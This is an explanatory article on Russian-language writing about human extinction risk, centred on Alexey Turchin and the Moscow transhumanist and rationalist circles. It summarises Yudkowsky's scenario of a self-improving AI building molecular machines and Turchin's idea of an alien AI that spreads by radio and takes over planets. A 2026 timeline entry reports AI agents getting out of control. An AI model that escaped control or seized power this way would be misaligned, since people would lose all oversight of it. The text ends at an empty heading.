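# Russian-language writing on global catastrophic risk and the Moscow rationalist community

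## Who wrote about human extinction in Russian, and where their ideas came from

Since about 2007, a handful of authors, most of them in Moscow, have produced a small body of Russian-language books, papers, translations and online essays on global catastrophic risks, which are events that could kill most or all of humanity. The early authors were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. They became interested in extinction because a global catastrophe would end their hopes of living for centuries. *Futurology. XXI Century* (Batin and Turchin, 2012) presents the choice between physical immortality and global catastrophe as the main dilemma of the future. From about 2011, a second, partly overlapping group formed in Moscow among readers of LessWrong, an English-language website about reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI.

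Alexey Turchin, by far the most prolific of these authors, gave a reason for doing this work in Russian when he started a newsletter on the subject. In *Russian x-risks newsletter, summer 2019*, Turchin (2019) argued that Russia combines high technical ability with poor management and a taste for risk, so a future global catastrophe might well have something to do with it. Most prevention work, however, goes on in the United States, Britain and Sweden, and good policies there may not help if the disaster starts somewhere else. As evidence that Russia is dangerous, he claims, without a source, that it has ten times as many air and car accidents as developed countries, but such accidents are weak evidence about weapons laboratories. His point about prevention doesn't depend on that figure, because a catastrophe that crosses borders can begin in a country where nobody is working on it.

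### The basic terms

A global catastrophic risk is a possible event that would seriously harm people across the world. Authors differ on how severe the harm must be. The American risk researcher Seth Baum (2011), in *Bibliography*, included events that would significantly harm civilisation at the global scale, or end it.

Existential risk is a narrower term for the risk of human extinction, or of permanently and drastically curtailing what humanity could become. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. A permanent world dictatorship could be existential even if everybody survived its arrival. The concept comes mainly from the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) described such risks as those that "threaten the entire future of humanity".

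An immortalist is a transhumanist whose first aim is to end death from ageing. Many also support cryonics, which means storing a body or brain at very low temperature in the hope of reviving the person later, though nobody has yet managed this.

The rationalist community and effective altruism (EA) are both English-speaking movements. The rationalist community consists of the people and groups that grew up around LessWrong, and its core text is the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning by the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. EA tries to find and do what helps others most, and reducing AI risk is one of its main causes.

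### The people

Danila Medvedev, a financial analyst from St Petersburg, was an early Russian transhumanist. When he took up transhumanism, a search for the word in Russian returned three results, all irrelevant, according to *Dr. Danila Medvedev*, a profile on the site of the Lifeboat Foundation, an American group concerned with existential risk. He translated the *Transhumanist FAQ* and put it online in 2002, followed in 2003 by *The Prospect of Immortality*, the Robert Ettinger book that launched cryonics. In May 2005 he helped found KrioRus, which the profile describes as the first cryonics company outside the United States. The profile is favorable to Medvedev, and even credits him with the fact that the head of the Russian Orthodox Church knows what transhumanism is.

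Medvedev also co-founded the Russian Transhumanist Movement, which most of the early authors passed through. The profile dates it to 2004, but Turchin recalled on LessWrong, in *avturchin's Shortform*, that four people organised it "around 2003": Medvedev, Valeria Pride, Igor Artuhov and Igor Kiriluk. Pride is best known as a co-founder and long-time head of KrioRus. Kiriluk (1974–2022) cared most about paradise engineering, the use of technology to abolish suffering, and translated its chief advocate, the British philosopher David Pearce. He belonged to both generations, as he also organised the first effective altruism meetup in Moscow, in about 2013.

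Mikhail Batin led the Science for Life Extension Foundation in Moscow. Medvedev was a vice-president there in 2008 and 2009, and Turchin, the main Russian author on human extinction, took a job there in 2010.

Turchin was born in Moscow in 1973 and studied physics and art history at Moscow State University. He has been active in the transhumanist movement since 2007, according to *Alexei Turchin*, a page by the Mormon Transhumanist Association, an American religious group that shares his interest in raising the dead. He wrote a novel, *Walk in the Forest*, about an attempt to create a world without suffering, and founded a startup called Digital Immortality Now. According to the Arch Mission Foundation's *Alexey Turchin*, the startup collects data about people so that they might one day return to life.

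Vyacheslav (Slava) Matyukhin and Mikhail Samin, of the younger Moscow group, came to the subject of human extinction through LessWrong and its literature, whereas the older writers had come to it through cryonics and life extension. Matyukhin founded Kocherga, a club where rationalists met and taught. Samin organised the Russian printing of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's novel-length fan fiction.

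Roman Yampolskiy, a Russian speaker born in Riga, is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville in Kentucky who fits neither group. He publishes in English on whether anyone can control an advanced AI.

The people who wrote about extinction were a minority among Russian transhumanists, most of whom focused on life extension, cryonics and human enhancement.

### Bostrom and Yudkowsky in English

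Writing on immortality appeared in Russian some years before writing on extinction. Medvedev translated texts on transhumanism and cryonics in 2002 and 2003. Bostrom was the lead author of the *Transhumanist FAQ*, but Medvedev did not agree with him on everything. In a 2003 essay, Medvedev claimed to find serious mathematical and logical errors in Bostrom's argument that people may be living in a computer simulation. The literature on extinction came from two men and reached Russian readers mainly through Turchin.

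In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) divided disasters into four kinds. In a bang, humanity dies out in a sudden disaster. In a crunch, people survive but permanently lose the chance to develop further. In a shriek, humanity passes its present limits but reaches only a narrow part of what would have been worth having. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation slowly loses the things people value. The scheme grouped extinction with other outcomes, including permanent stagnation.

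In the paper, Bostrom also proposed a rule he called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. In a note he observed that a million dollars could greatly increase the amount of research on existential risk, while the same sum spent on world peace would have a negligible effect. One more person or grant makes a large difference where almost nobody is working, which was encouraging for a lone researcher in Moscow.

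In another note, Bostrom wrote that if a good future must include a large share of the people alive now, then the present death rate, which he put at 150,000 people a day, is part of a disaster already under way, which he called a "shriek". He offered this only as an exception for readers who hold that view of the future, but most immortalists do hold it. A Russian reader could find in the founding paper on existential risk both a case for caution and a reason to count every day of delay in ending ageing as a loss.

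Yudkowsky supplied the argument about AI. He worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Yudkowsky (2006) drafted a chapter on AI for a book that Bostrom was editing with the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković. Oxford University Press published the book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, in 2008. The chapter opens with a warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

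1. An AI able to improve its own design might go from modest ability to far beyond human ability in a short time.
2. Such an AI would look for a fast way to act on the physical world. Yudkowsky imagined it ordering custom-made proteins from a laboratory and using them to build molecular machines, perhaps within a week.
3. With those machines it could rearrange matter to suit its goals. People would die unless the goals specifically provided for them, and the AI would need no hatred of anyone for this to happen.
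4. The first AI to cross the threshold would probably settle the outcome for everyone. Somebody therefore has to get its goals right at the first attempt, before anyone builds a careless one.

The whole argument depends on its first step, a sharp jump in intelligence. Yudkowsky thought such jumps likely, but he admitted that he could not calculate this from a confirmed theory, and he described the protein scenario as one he had simply thought up. He added that if no sharp jump came, the effort spent preparing for one would still be useful for making most AIs safe.

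The chapter appealed to immortalists in a way that a book on nuclear war could not, because on Yudkowsky's account the most dangerous technology was also the most likely route to what they wanted. He wrote that a safe AI with the same molecular tools would have the power to eliminate disease, and that curing cancer would be a mere special case. He had also considered making people more intelligent instead of building AI, but chose AI because he did not expect human enhancement to arrive in time.

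### Turchin's translations

The Lifeboat Foundation's *Alexei Valerievich Turchin* lists five works that Turchin put into Russian, and adds that he was responsible for all the Russian translations on its site. It gives the titles without their authors, but they are easy to identify:

- Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), the paper with the four kinds of disaster.
- Bostrom's *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* (1999), about an argument that starts from basic probability theory and a few innocent-looking factual assumptions, and concludes that humanity is much likelier to die out soon than people think. Bostrom himself considers the argument inconclusive.
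- *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, on the chance that a physics experiment or a natural event destroys the Earth.
- Yudkowsky's chapter on AI as a factor in global risk (draft of 2006).
- Yudkowsky's companion chapter, from the same book, on the mental errors that distort judgements of risk. People tend, for example, to rate an event as unlikely when they cannot recall an instance of it, and nobody can recall a human extinction.

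The list doesn't date the translations, but Turchin probably did most of them in 2007 and 2008. He joined the movement in 2007, and the same profile describes him as still working on his book *Structure of the Global Catastrophe*, which came out in 2008. He had translated both Bostrom and Yudkowsky by June 2010, according to a biography from that month attached to *Is SETI Downloading an AI an X-Risk?*, a page of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET).

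Some of this work also appeared outside transhumanist sites. Bostrom's *Угрозы существованию человечества* ("Threats to the Existence of Humanity"), with Turchin named as translator, is on a Russian site about synergetics, the study of how order arises in complex systems. Turchin had to invent terms for Bostrom's categories, translating "crunch" as *suzhenie* ("narrowing") and "shriek" as *skrip* ("creak"). On his website, Bostrom notes Russian versions of the three papers in Turchin's list and of a fourth, *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), but does not name the translators. It is not known how many people read any of these translations.

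Turchin soon built on the work he had translated, including in his argument about SETI, the search for radio signals from other civilisations. He assumes that other civilisations exist within radio range but too far away to visit, and that a computer program can become a self-improving AI. A civilisation with such an AI could then spread by broadcasting it. The signal would begin with simple video that taught the senders' language and promised great benefits, then describe a computer and a program to run on it. If anyone built the computer and ran the program, the AI would take over their planet and use it to send out more copies of itself. On this view, listening is more dangerous than transmitting, the reverse of the usual worry.

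The self-improving program comes from Yudkowsky and the interest in unusual routes to extinction comes from Bostrom, but the combination goes beyond both texts he had translated. Nobody has evidence for the argument's first premise, and the attack works only if the people who receive the signal agree to run the program.

These writers also drew on Russian thought, though mostly for ideas about immortality. Turchin draws on Nikolai Fedorov, the nineteenth-century Moscow librarian who taught that humanity's common task was to bring all the dead back to life. Fedorov was a forerunner of Russian cosmism, a school of thought that combined resurrection with the settlement of space.

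Turchin's reading belongs to the first of three waves of research on existential risk that Beard and Torres distinguish in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*. The first wave was openly transhumanist and techno-utopian. The second grew out of longtermism, the view that the long-term future matters enormously in ethics, and had close ties to effective altruism. These two waves reached Moscow in the same order, and the people of Kocherga belong with the second.

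### Timeline, 2007 to 2026

- 2007: Turchin becomes active in the Russian Transhumanist Movement. On 21 March a group of transhumanists, Medvedev among them, gives a presentation in the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, at the invitation of the Liberal Democratic Party of Russia.
- 2008: Turchin's first books on extinction appear. The publications page of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, lists Turchin's *Structure of the global catastrophe* (2008). The publisher Evropa brings out Turchin's *Война и еще 25 сценариев конца света* (2008) ("War and 25 More Scenarios for the End of the World").
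- 2010: Turchin starts work at the Science for Life Extension Foundation.
- 2011: Readers of LessWrong begin to meet in Moscow.
- 2012: Batin and Turchin publish their book on futurology.
- About 2013: Kiriluk organises Moscow's first effective altruism meetup.
- 2014: Volunteers have translated *Smarter Than Us*, a short book on AI risk by the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong, and listic (2014), in *Russian native speakers wanted as editors (translating "Smarter Than Us")*, asks for people to correct the text.
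- 2018: In *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), Turchin proposes a Plan A to prevent a catastrophe and a Plan B to survive one.
- 2019: Turchin publishes the first issue of his English-language newsletter on Russia and global risk.
- 2021: An English-language magazine covers his ideas about AI, in proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* (2021).
- 2022: Kiriluk dies, and his friends arrange his cryopreservation.
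- 2026: After a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents gets out of control, avturchin argues on LessWrong that people should assume a rogue AI which has reached the internet is still there unless someone can prove otherwise.

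## The Russian monographs on extinction risks, 2007 to 2015

Turchin wrote or co-wrote the period's three main Russian books on human extinction. The first two came out in 2008 and the third in 2012.

*Structure of the Global Catastrophe*, subtitled "Risks of human extinction in the XXI century", appeared online as the second volume in the series "Dialogues about the Future", edited by I. V. Sledzevsky and V. Prajd (presumably Valeria Pride of KrioRus). Turchin also published it through Lulu, an American print-on-demand self-publishing company. The English title of Bostrom's foreword is *Parenthetical Word in Alexei Turchins Structure of the Global Catastrophe* (2008). This is probably a mistranslation, because the Russian *vvodnoe slovo* can mean either "introductory remarks" or, in grammar, "parenthetical word". Bostrom's name helped a little-known Russian author considerably, but a foreword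 does not replace peer review, which Lulu does not provide.

Evropa, a conventional publisher, issued *War and 25 More Scenarios for the End of the World* as a 320-page paperback. The title presents the subject as a number of separate disasters, with war first. This is the usual approach for general readers, and the one that the word "structure" in the other title was meant to improve on.

*Futurology. XXI Century* is a large-format hardback of 263 pages. It presents two possible futures, extinction and physical immortality, and Batin and Turchin wanted to persuade readers to work for immortality. They held that humanity might make the choice within this century and that each person shares responsibility for the result. This is an effective way to recruit people, but it leaves out some futures. Research on ageing could go slowly and no catastrophe happen, so that people keep dying at about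 the usual age. Or people could learn to stop ageing and then die in a war.

Turchin also wrote shorter Russian pieces in this period. The Lifeboat Foundation lists two, *Observer Fate* and *Natural Disasters and Anthropic Principle*. Both discuss a bias he often returned to, which arises because only survivors can study past dangers.

The Russian literature on AI started from the work by Yudkowsky and Bostrom that Turchin had translated. In these years he also looked for routes to catastrophe that neither of them had described, such as an alien AI that arrives as a radio signal.

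### Catastrophe as a structure

Turchin considers the links between dangers crucial, and he tried to work them out in *Structure*. Someone who only lists dangers asks whether each could kill everyone and discards those that couldn't. Studying the links also means asking what state each disaster would leave the world in, and which other disasters would then become more likely or harder to survive.

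An example with invented numbers shows how much links between disasters can matter. Suppose that two disasters each have a 10 per cent chance of happening this century, and that humanity would survive either one alone, but the two together would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. A list that treats each disaster separately would count neither as a cause of extinction. If the disasters are independent, the chance that both happen is 1 per cent, and the chance of extinction is 0.5 per cent. If the first raises the chance of the second from 10 to 50 per cent, the chance of both becomes 5 per cent and the chance of extinction 2.5 per cent. This fivefold increase comes entirely from the link, since neither disaster has become worse in itself.

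As one example, Turchin suggests that if a disaster killed 99 per cent of people but left all the dogs alive, the dogs would go feral and eventually start to hunt the survivors. He calls such things dangerous leftovers. A list of hazards would never include dogs, because they become a threat only after something else has happened. Dogs seem unlikely to kill all the survivors, since 1 per cent of humanity is still around 80 million people, some of them armed. But the same reasoning applies to leftovers that are much harder to defend against, such as abandoned reactors and stores of germs.

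Nuclear war makes a better case, because researchers have studied several of the steps. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a survey of possible causes by a Cambridge researcher, gives the material for a chain like this:

1. Two countries fire a large number of nuclear weapons at each other. Cities, industrial sites and oilfields burn.
2. Smoke rises into the upper atmosphere and reduces sunlight for a period of years.
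3. Crops fail across much of the world. One team estimates that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan.
4. Power and food supplies break down, and cities quickly become uninhabitable.
5. A second threat arrives while the survivors are still too poor and disorganised to deal with it.

Scientists dispute the second step, and another team has predicted much less soot and a milder outcome. The last step is also weak, because it depends on what the second threat is. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of an asteroid that a ruined civilisation could no longer deflect, but he reports odds of only 1 in 120,000 that an asteroid more than a kilometre across will hit the Earth in the coming century. If recovery took ten years, the odds of an impact in that time would be about 1 in 1.2 million. An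 engineered disease is a more worrying second threat, because the war itself might lead somebody to release it.

The fossil record gives the idea some support. During the extinction at the end of the Permian period, about 250 million years ago, the climate warmed, the oceans turned more acidic and lost oxygen, and methane escaped into the air. The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago hit a world already under stress from huge volcanic eruptions in India. But some of these processes took thousands of years, and the victims, unlike humans, could not store food or build shelters. ÓhÉigeartaigh accepts that disasters may well set one another off, but still considers total human extinction "a very high bar", even for several threats combined. The structural view is therefore well supported as an account of how a catastrophe gets worse, but it is still unclear whether the final step, from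 a few million survivors to none, is at all likely.

Examining every combination of dangers is also impractical, because a list of 100 contains 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. Turchin ran into this problem when he drew a causal map of every global risk. The map ran from evolution and the build-up of human biases to the end of the world, and it had so many tangled elements that people found it hard to read. He concluded that people understand small causal maps, with fewer than ten elements, better. Ten elements still make 45 pairs, but a person can at least look at each one.

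English-language researchers came to similar concerns later. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2024 paper by Arnscheidt and colleagues that criticised early work on global catastrophic risk for concentrating on hazards and neglecting what amplifies them or leaves societies vulnerable. Turchin's 2008 book was an exception, at least in aim, but it was in Russian, and few of the later critics could have read it.

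### The map of extinction risks

Turchin says he likes to make exhaustive lists, and in about 2015 he set out to list every way humanity could die out. He soon reached around 100 items, though he did not think all of them were really dangerous, and then arranged them in a chart. Readers took more interest in his charts than in plain text, so he planned to rearrange his book to start each chapter with a chart, which the text would then explain. He said the chart and the book had mostly the same content, which makes the chart a fair guide to the range of dangers he had in mind.

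He wanted something like the periodic table of the elements, in which the position of known items would help him predict unknown ones. He sorted the dangers by their basic killing mechanism and the historical period in which they could occur. He also graded each danger as main, possible or hypothetical.

The comparison with chemistry is weak. Mendeleev could predict missing elements because chemical properties recur in a regular pattern. Turchin chose his variables himself, and no known law connects them, so an empty box in his chart might represent an undiscovered danger or no danger at all. An empty box can still be useful by prompting someone to ask what danger might fit it, but it isn't evidence that such a danger exists.

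The periods on the map also depend on a forecast. Turchin took it from Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who argues that technology improves exponentially, and on this basis he expected extremely powerful technologies by the middle of the century. The forecast does not fit easily with what he had learned from Yudkowsky. If technology improves along a smooth curve, each danger arises at a roughly predictable date. But if an AI could go from modest to superhuman ability in a short time, superhuman AI might arrive well before the curve predicts, and many of the dangers in the later columns would then never arise.

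When Turchin posted the map on LessWrong, one reader objected that it mixed human extinction with the collapse of civilisation. The reader argued that running out of resources, for instance, could not kill everyone, and that fascism was bad but did not threaten the species with extinction. The reader also wrote that one box on the map described a future he would welcome, and that voluntary extinction was missing. Turchin replied that he meant to show only extinction, but that a collapse or a dangerous ideology raises the probability of extinction. He proposed moving such things to a separate line at the bottom called "second level risks".

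This was a good answer, and it follows from the structural view. A plain list has no sensible place for fascism, because including it makes it look like something that could kill everyone, as an asteroid could, while omitting it leaves out the wars and weapons programmes that fascists might start. A second level solves the problem if the author can say which first-level danger each entry makes more likely, and how. Otherwise almost anything bad would qualify, since most bad things make most other bad things a little more likely.

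The 2025 survey makes much the same distinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks pollution, soil erosion and resource exhaustion could make civilisation considerably less resilient, but he finds it implausible that they would lead directly to extinction. He covers fewer than twenty causes, while Turchin covers about a hundred. The natural causes are volcanic eruptions, asteroids, exploding stars and the slow brightening of the Sun. The human causes are climate change, ecological damage, disease, nuclear war, AI, physics experiments and technologies not yet invented. He does not include voluntary extinction either.

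Turchin's list is longer mostly because he included any cause with a conceivable mechanism, marking the doubtful ones as hypothetical, while ÓhÉigeartaigh included only causes that the current academic literature considers plausible. The shorter list is plainly better for a minister with an hour to spare. The longer one is for people who want to find out what the academic literature has missed, and Turchin had a personal reason to think it had missed a lot.

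### A probe to the Earth's core

In 2008, while working on *Structure*, Turchin asked Aranovich, a geologist and old family friend, to look over the book. They began to discuss Stevenson's probe, a proposed scientific vehicle that would carry instruments to the Earth's core by melting through the mantle. The probe would be a drop of molten iron weighing at least 60,000 tons, by Turchin's figure. He considered it feasible in theory but impossible in practice.

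Ćirković, Bostrom's co-editor, had written an article against the proposal. He argued that the probe would leave a channel of molten debris, and that the pressure in the core could force material up through it. Gas would then burst out as if from a giant volcano, change the composition of the atmosphere and kill all life on Earth.

Aranovich told Turchin that his own institute had designed an improved version that would be simpler and cheaper. It replaced the iron with a special nuclear reactor, which would melt the rock with its own heat and descend at 1,000 kilometres a month, reaching the core, some 2,900 kilometres down, in about three months. The institute kept the details secret and had no money to build the device. Turchin suggested never building it, because it might become the cheapest and most effective doomsday weapon. A government could use it to blackmail the world, in the style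 of Herman Kahn, the American nuclear strategist who wrote about doomsday machines.

Turchin was most surprised by how easily he had come across it. Aranovich was not involved in extinction research and did not fully recognise that he was describing a way to destroy humanity. Turchin reasoned that if one family friend knew of one, scientists in other fields must know of many more.

The story is a useful test of whether a survey should include very unlikely dangers, because this one is about as unlikely as a danger can be while still having a mechanism. The only evidence for the reactor version is one man's memory of a conversation about a secret design. The mechanism is also doubtful, since hot mantle rock flows under pressure and might well close up behind the probe. Turchin's inference about other fields is weaker than it looks, too. He had asked a geologist to comment on a book about the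 end of the world, so it isn't surprising that the geologist thought of a geological cause. A chemist or an oceanographer might well suggest a similar idea, but collecting such ideas would not tell Turchin how many of them would work.

A low probability isn't enough reason to exclude the probe, however, because serious surveys already include dangers that are almost certainly not real. ÓhÉigeartaigh discusses the fear that a particle collider could create a black hole or another object that would destroy the Earth. He reports that the risk is zero under the physical theories most scientists favour, and that cosmic rays constantly collide at much higher energies without harm. Estimates of the risk from one American collider ranged from 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100,000. He includes the subject because physicists took the worry seriously enough to examine it. His survey does not mention the Earth's-core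 probe.

Experts also sometimes come to take exotic dangers more seriously. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on mirror bacteria, artificial organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. They thought such bacteria would probably escape their natural predators and the immune systems of people, animals and plants. A compiler who listed "mirror-image life" as a hypothetical risk in 2008 would have been right to include it, even though it would have seemed eccentric at the time.

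The probe belongs on a map like Turchin's, under "hypothetical", where it takes up only one box and might lead a geophysicist to spend an afternoon on the calculation, but it doesn't belong in advice to governments until someone has done that calculation. The main danger with long lists is that readers lose track of how much weight each box deserves. How likely this is depends on how well the author has graded the boxes.

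### Where the probabilities came from

Turchin's map gave probabilities for 2030 and 2050. When a reader asked how he had arrived at them, Turchin answered that the numbers were "more or less arbitrary". He wanted them to show that the risks were high and growing, and to total about 50 per cent, because other authors had reached similar figures. He cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of 30 per cent over 200 years and the British astronomer Martin Rees's of 50 per cent over 100 years.

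This was candid, but Turchin had taken a total that other people proposed and divided it among the boxes on his map, so his numbers add no new information and the total can't count as independent support for their estimates. He also seems to have remembered the sources imperfectly. Leslie's 30 per cent was for the next five centuries, and Rees was writing about whether our present civilisation would survive the century. The collapse of civilisation is a lower threshold than extinction, and the other reader had complained about confusing the two.

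The periods also differ. If the risk stays constant from year to year, Rees's 50 per cent in a century amounts to about 22 per cent for the 35 years from 2015 to 2050. Leslie's figure amounts to about 6 per cent as Turchin quoted it, and to between 2 and 3 per cent as Leslie gave it. Reaching 50 per cent by 2050 requires assuming that the danger is rising steeply. Turchin assumed this based on Kurzweil's curve, so the total depends on the curve and hardly at all on Leslie's or Rees's estimates.

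Turchin's defence was that probability means something different for human extinction. Extinction would happen only once and leave nobody to observe it, so no one can measure its frequency. He thought the best anyone can do is show how much they would stake on one scenario relative to another. Many philosophers would accept this account of such probabilities, but it doesn't excuse arbitrary figures, since a person who would bet at given odds should be able to explain why.

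Other researchers have better methods but not much better evidence. The most solid figure is for natural dangers. One team used the length of time that humans and their close relatives have survived to estimate that the chance of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 per century. Practically all of any large total risk must therefore come from human activity, and estimates of that risk are opinions. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that specialists surveyed in 2008, the year of Turchin's first two books, put the risk of extinction before 2100 at 19 per cent. The philosopher Toby Ord later put the risk of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at one in six, with AI alone contributing one in ten, and said that he meant only to give the right order of magnitude.

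An estimate of one half by mid-century is well above what most specialists would say, though all of them are guessing. ÓhÉigeartaigh names three obstacles to estimating such probabilities: some of the events are extremely rare, some have never happened, and some involve several risks or trends acting together. The third is a particular problem for Turchin, because taking the links between dangers more seriously means having to guess more probabilities.

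He later looked for a way to rank dangers without such figures. In *Global catastrophic and existential risks communication scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2021) argued that probabilities of existential risk are ambiguous and leave out some aspects of the danger. They proposed a colour scale instead, modelled on the Torino scale that astronomers use for asteroids. Colours avoid false precision, but someone still has to assign one to each danger, usually without anything like the orbit calculations that astronomers can use for Torino ratings.

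### Whether to publish such a list

A catalogue of ways to kill everyone might be most useful to the few people who want to do it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which carried out nerve agent attacks and tried to turn anthrax into a weapon, hoped to wipe out all of humanity except its own few thousand members. Progress in biology is reducing the money and skill that a small group would need for such an attack.

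Turchin took the objection seriously and asked people to send him dangerous ideas in private. If they believed that any mention of an idea would make extinction more likely, they should tell him only that it existed. He had offered prizes for improvements to an earlier map, on how to prevent extinction, and found that they helped. He offered none for the map of risks because he did not want to encourage people to be too creative in thinking up new risks.

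Turchin also thought that prevention was impossible without a list of the dangers. His chart of ways to prevent a catastrophe includes giving up dangerous science (Turchin, 2014), but nobody can give up a line of research as dangerous until someone has identified it as such. The Aranovich story is his best argument for publishing a list. A scientist who doesn't realise that his project could be a weapon won't take any care over it, and a published list might alert him.

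His own conduct shows how hard the rules are to apply. He justified telling the story of the reactor probe by saying that a film, *The China Syndrome*, had already suggested something similar. The film, about an accident at a nuclear power station, did make the image of a reactor melting down into the Earth familiar, but it did not propose deliberately sending one to the core to hold the world to ransom. The harm in this case is probably nil, because the design is secret and may not work. But he himself added the suggestion that a harmless-looking project could serve as a weapon, which is the kind of information the objection is about.

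The rules also rely on each contributor to judge how dangerous an idea is, and Aranovich had misjudged the danger. A determined person can learn that a search is worthwhile just from reading that some unnamed method exists.

Much depends on the type of danger, so a single policy for a hundred of them makes little sense. Nobody can use the knowledge that exploding stars are dangerous to cause harm. A nuclear war requires a nuclear arsenal, and the governments that have one already know what it can do. The objection is strongest in biology, where the idea may be the hardest thing to obtain and everything else is getting cheaper. There, naming a broad category such as engineered disease gives readers nearly all of the benefit, and each further detail is more useful for causing harm than for preventing it.

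## Estimating risk from the record of those who survived

Geologists estimate how often large asteroids strike the Earth by dating craters, and how often the largest volcanoes erupt by dating ash. Turchin thinks these records make the planet look safer than it is, because a disaster that killed everyone would have left no geologists. Researchers call this bias an observation selection effect. He wrote about it in *Natural Disasters and Anthropic Principle* and gave his conclusions in English on the Lifeboat Foundation's site. Turchin's argument goes roughly like this:

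1. Observers can appear only on a planet where no disaster has prevented it.
2. They will therefore find no fatal disaster in their past, whether such disasters are common or rare.
3. So a quiet past is weak evidence of a safe future.
4. Intelligent life is a very rare outcome, which suggests that some of the conditions it needs lie close to the limits of stability.
5. Some disasters may therefore be overdue, and a small human disturbance could start one this century.

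Bostrom and Tegmark, in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe*, had already warned against inferring safety from the absence of past catastrophes. They based their estimate on the date of the Earth's formation, which is not subject to the same bias. If disasters that sterilise whole regions of space were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe. The Earth formed rather late, so such disasters probably happen less than once in a billion years. Turchin added the last two steps, about fragility.

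### The survivor formula

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out how large the bias could be. Suppose that a disaster has probability P in some period, and that humanity would survive it with probability Q. There is no disaster with probability 1 − P. A disaster comes and people live through it with probability PQ. Otherwise everyone dies and nobody records anything. Among those who are left to look, the chance of finding the disaster in their past is

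PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Their example is a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. They suppose that such an eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a million years, and that humanity would have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 have no eruption, and people survive on 50 of the other 500. That leaves people on 550 planets, and on 50 of these, or about 9 per cent, the rocks contain traces of an eruption. The true chance of an eruption, 50 per cent, is 5.5 times as high.

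The size of the bias depends mostly on Q, the chance that people survive the disaster. If Q were 90 per cent, the same calculation would give 47 per cent instead of 50, a negligible difference. As Q approaches zero, the error grows without limit, because a disaster that kills everyone can never appear in a survivor's record.

Ćirković and colleagues thought the bias could affect estimates for asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and very strong solar flares. They plotted known craters by size and age, and the part of the chart for large, recent craters was almost empty. They pointed out that nobody could find the crater of an object 100 kilometres across that struck in the last million years, since nobody would be here to look. This is true, but the chart would look much the same if such objects were very rare.

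### Evidence from elsewhere

The formula applies only when people estimate a danger from the Earth's own past, and they can estimate several dangers in other ways. Astronomers can count asteroids through telescopes, and Ćirković and colleagues accepted that this is now a better guide than craters. Astronomers can also use nearby stars to work out the chance that a passing star will pull the Earth out of its orbit. The Moon keeps its craters far longer than the Earth does, but scientists can't yet date large numbers of them precisely, and most of the big ones come from a bombardment about four billion years ago.

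Turchin makes similar exceptions. He sees no bias in estimates for supernovae or gamma-ray bursts (brief, intense flashes of radiation from distant galaxies), because astronomers see so many far away. He also accepts part of the cosmic-ray argument for the safety of particle colliders, because if such collisions could create something that consumes planets, astronomers would see other bodies collapsing for no apparent reason. The argument doesn't cover vacuum collapse, which would spread through the universe and destroy any observers.

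For supervolcanoes and the climate, however, the Earth's own history is still the main evidence, so the argument matters most there.

### Whether survival is itself evidence

The Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas raised a more basic objection in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepts the formula but denies that survivors should correct their estimates upwards. Survivors need to work out what P probably is from what they have found, whereas the formula describes what they will probably find if the true chance is P. To estimate P, they also have to count their own survival as evidence.

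Suppose people look back over eleven periods and find one eruption. They know that any eruption leaves them a 10 per cent chance of survival, and they are deciding whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

- If the chance is 1 in 2, they had only about a 0.14 per cent chance of lasting eleven periods. If it is 1 in 11, they had a 39 per cent chance. Their survival favours the lower figure by about 280 to 1.
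- Among people who do last eleven periods, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2. This is the effect that the formula describes.
- Taken together, the evidence favours 1 in 11, the frequency they actually observed, by about 72 to 1.

Anyone who uses the formula to raise the estimate counts the 4 to 1 but leaves out the 280 to 1. Thomas concludes that the observed frequency is a fair guide to the true one if the record is long enough.

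Thomas uses a case about diet to answer the objection that people learn nothing from having survived, since they were bound to find that they had. A researcher who picks ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing from the fact that none has had a fatal heart attack. But if he had picked ten people on the diet at random when they were young, and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet.

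To decide which case humanity resembles, Thomas imagines a Martian who is in no danger and has studied the Earth's history. She would certainly take the Earth's long survival as a sign that fatal eruptions are rare. A person on Earth can know all the same history and differs only in knowing "I am the one on Earth", which seems to have no bearing on volcanoes.

The weak point is what people should believe before they know who they are. They would have to compare possible worlds containing many people with worlds containing few, and philosophers disagree about how to do this. Thomas thinks people shouldn't have to settle this before reasoning about chances in the ordinary way, but he expects others to disagree. He seems to be right on the narrower question of volcanoes, because people would otherwise have to ignore evidence that any outsider would use.

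### Turchin's replies

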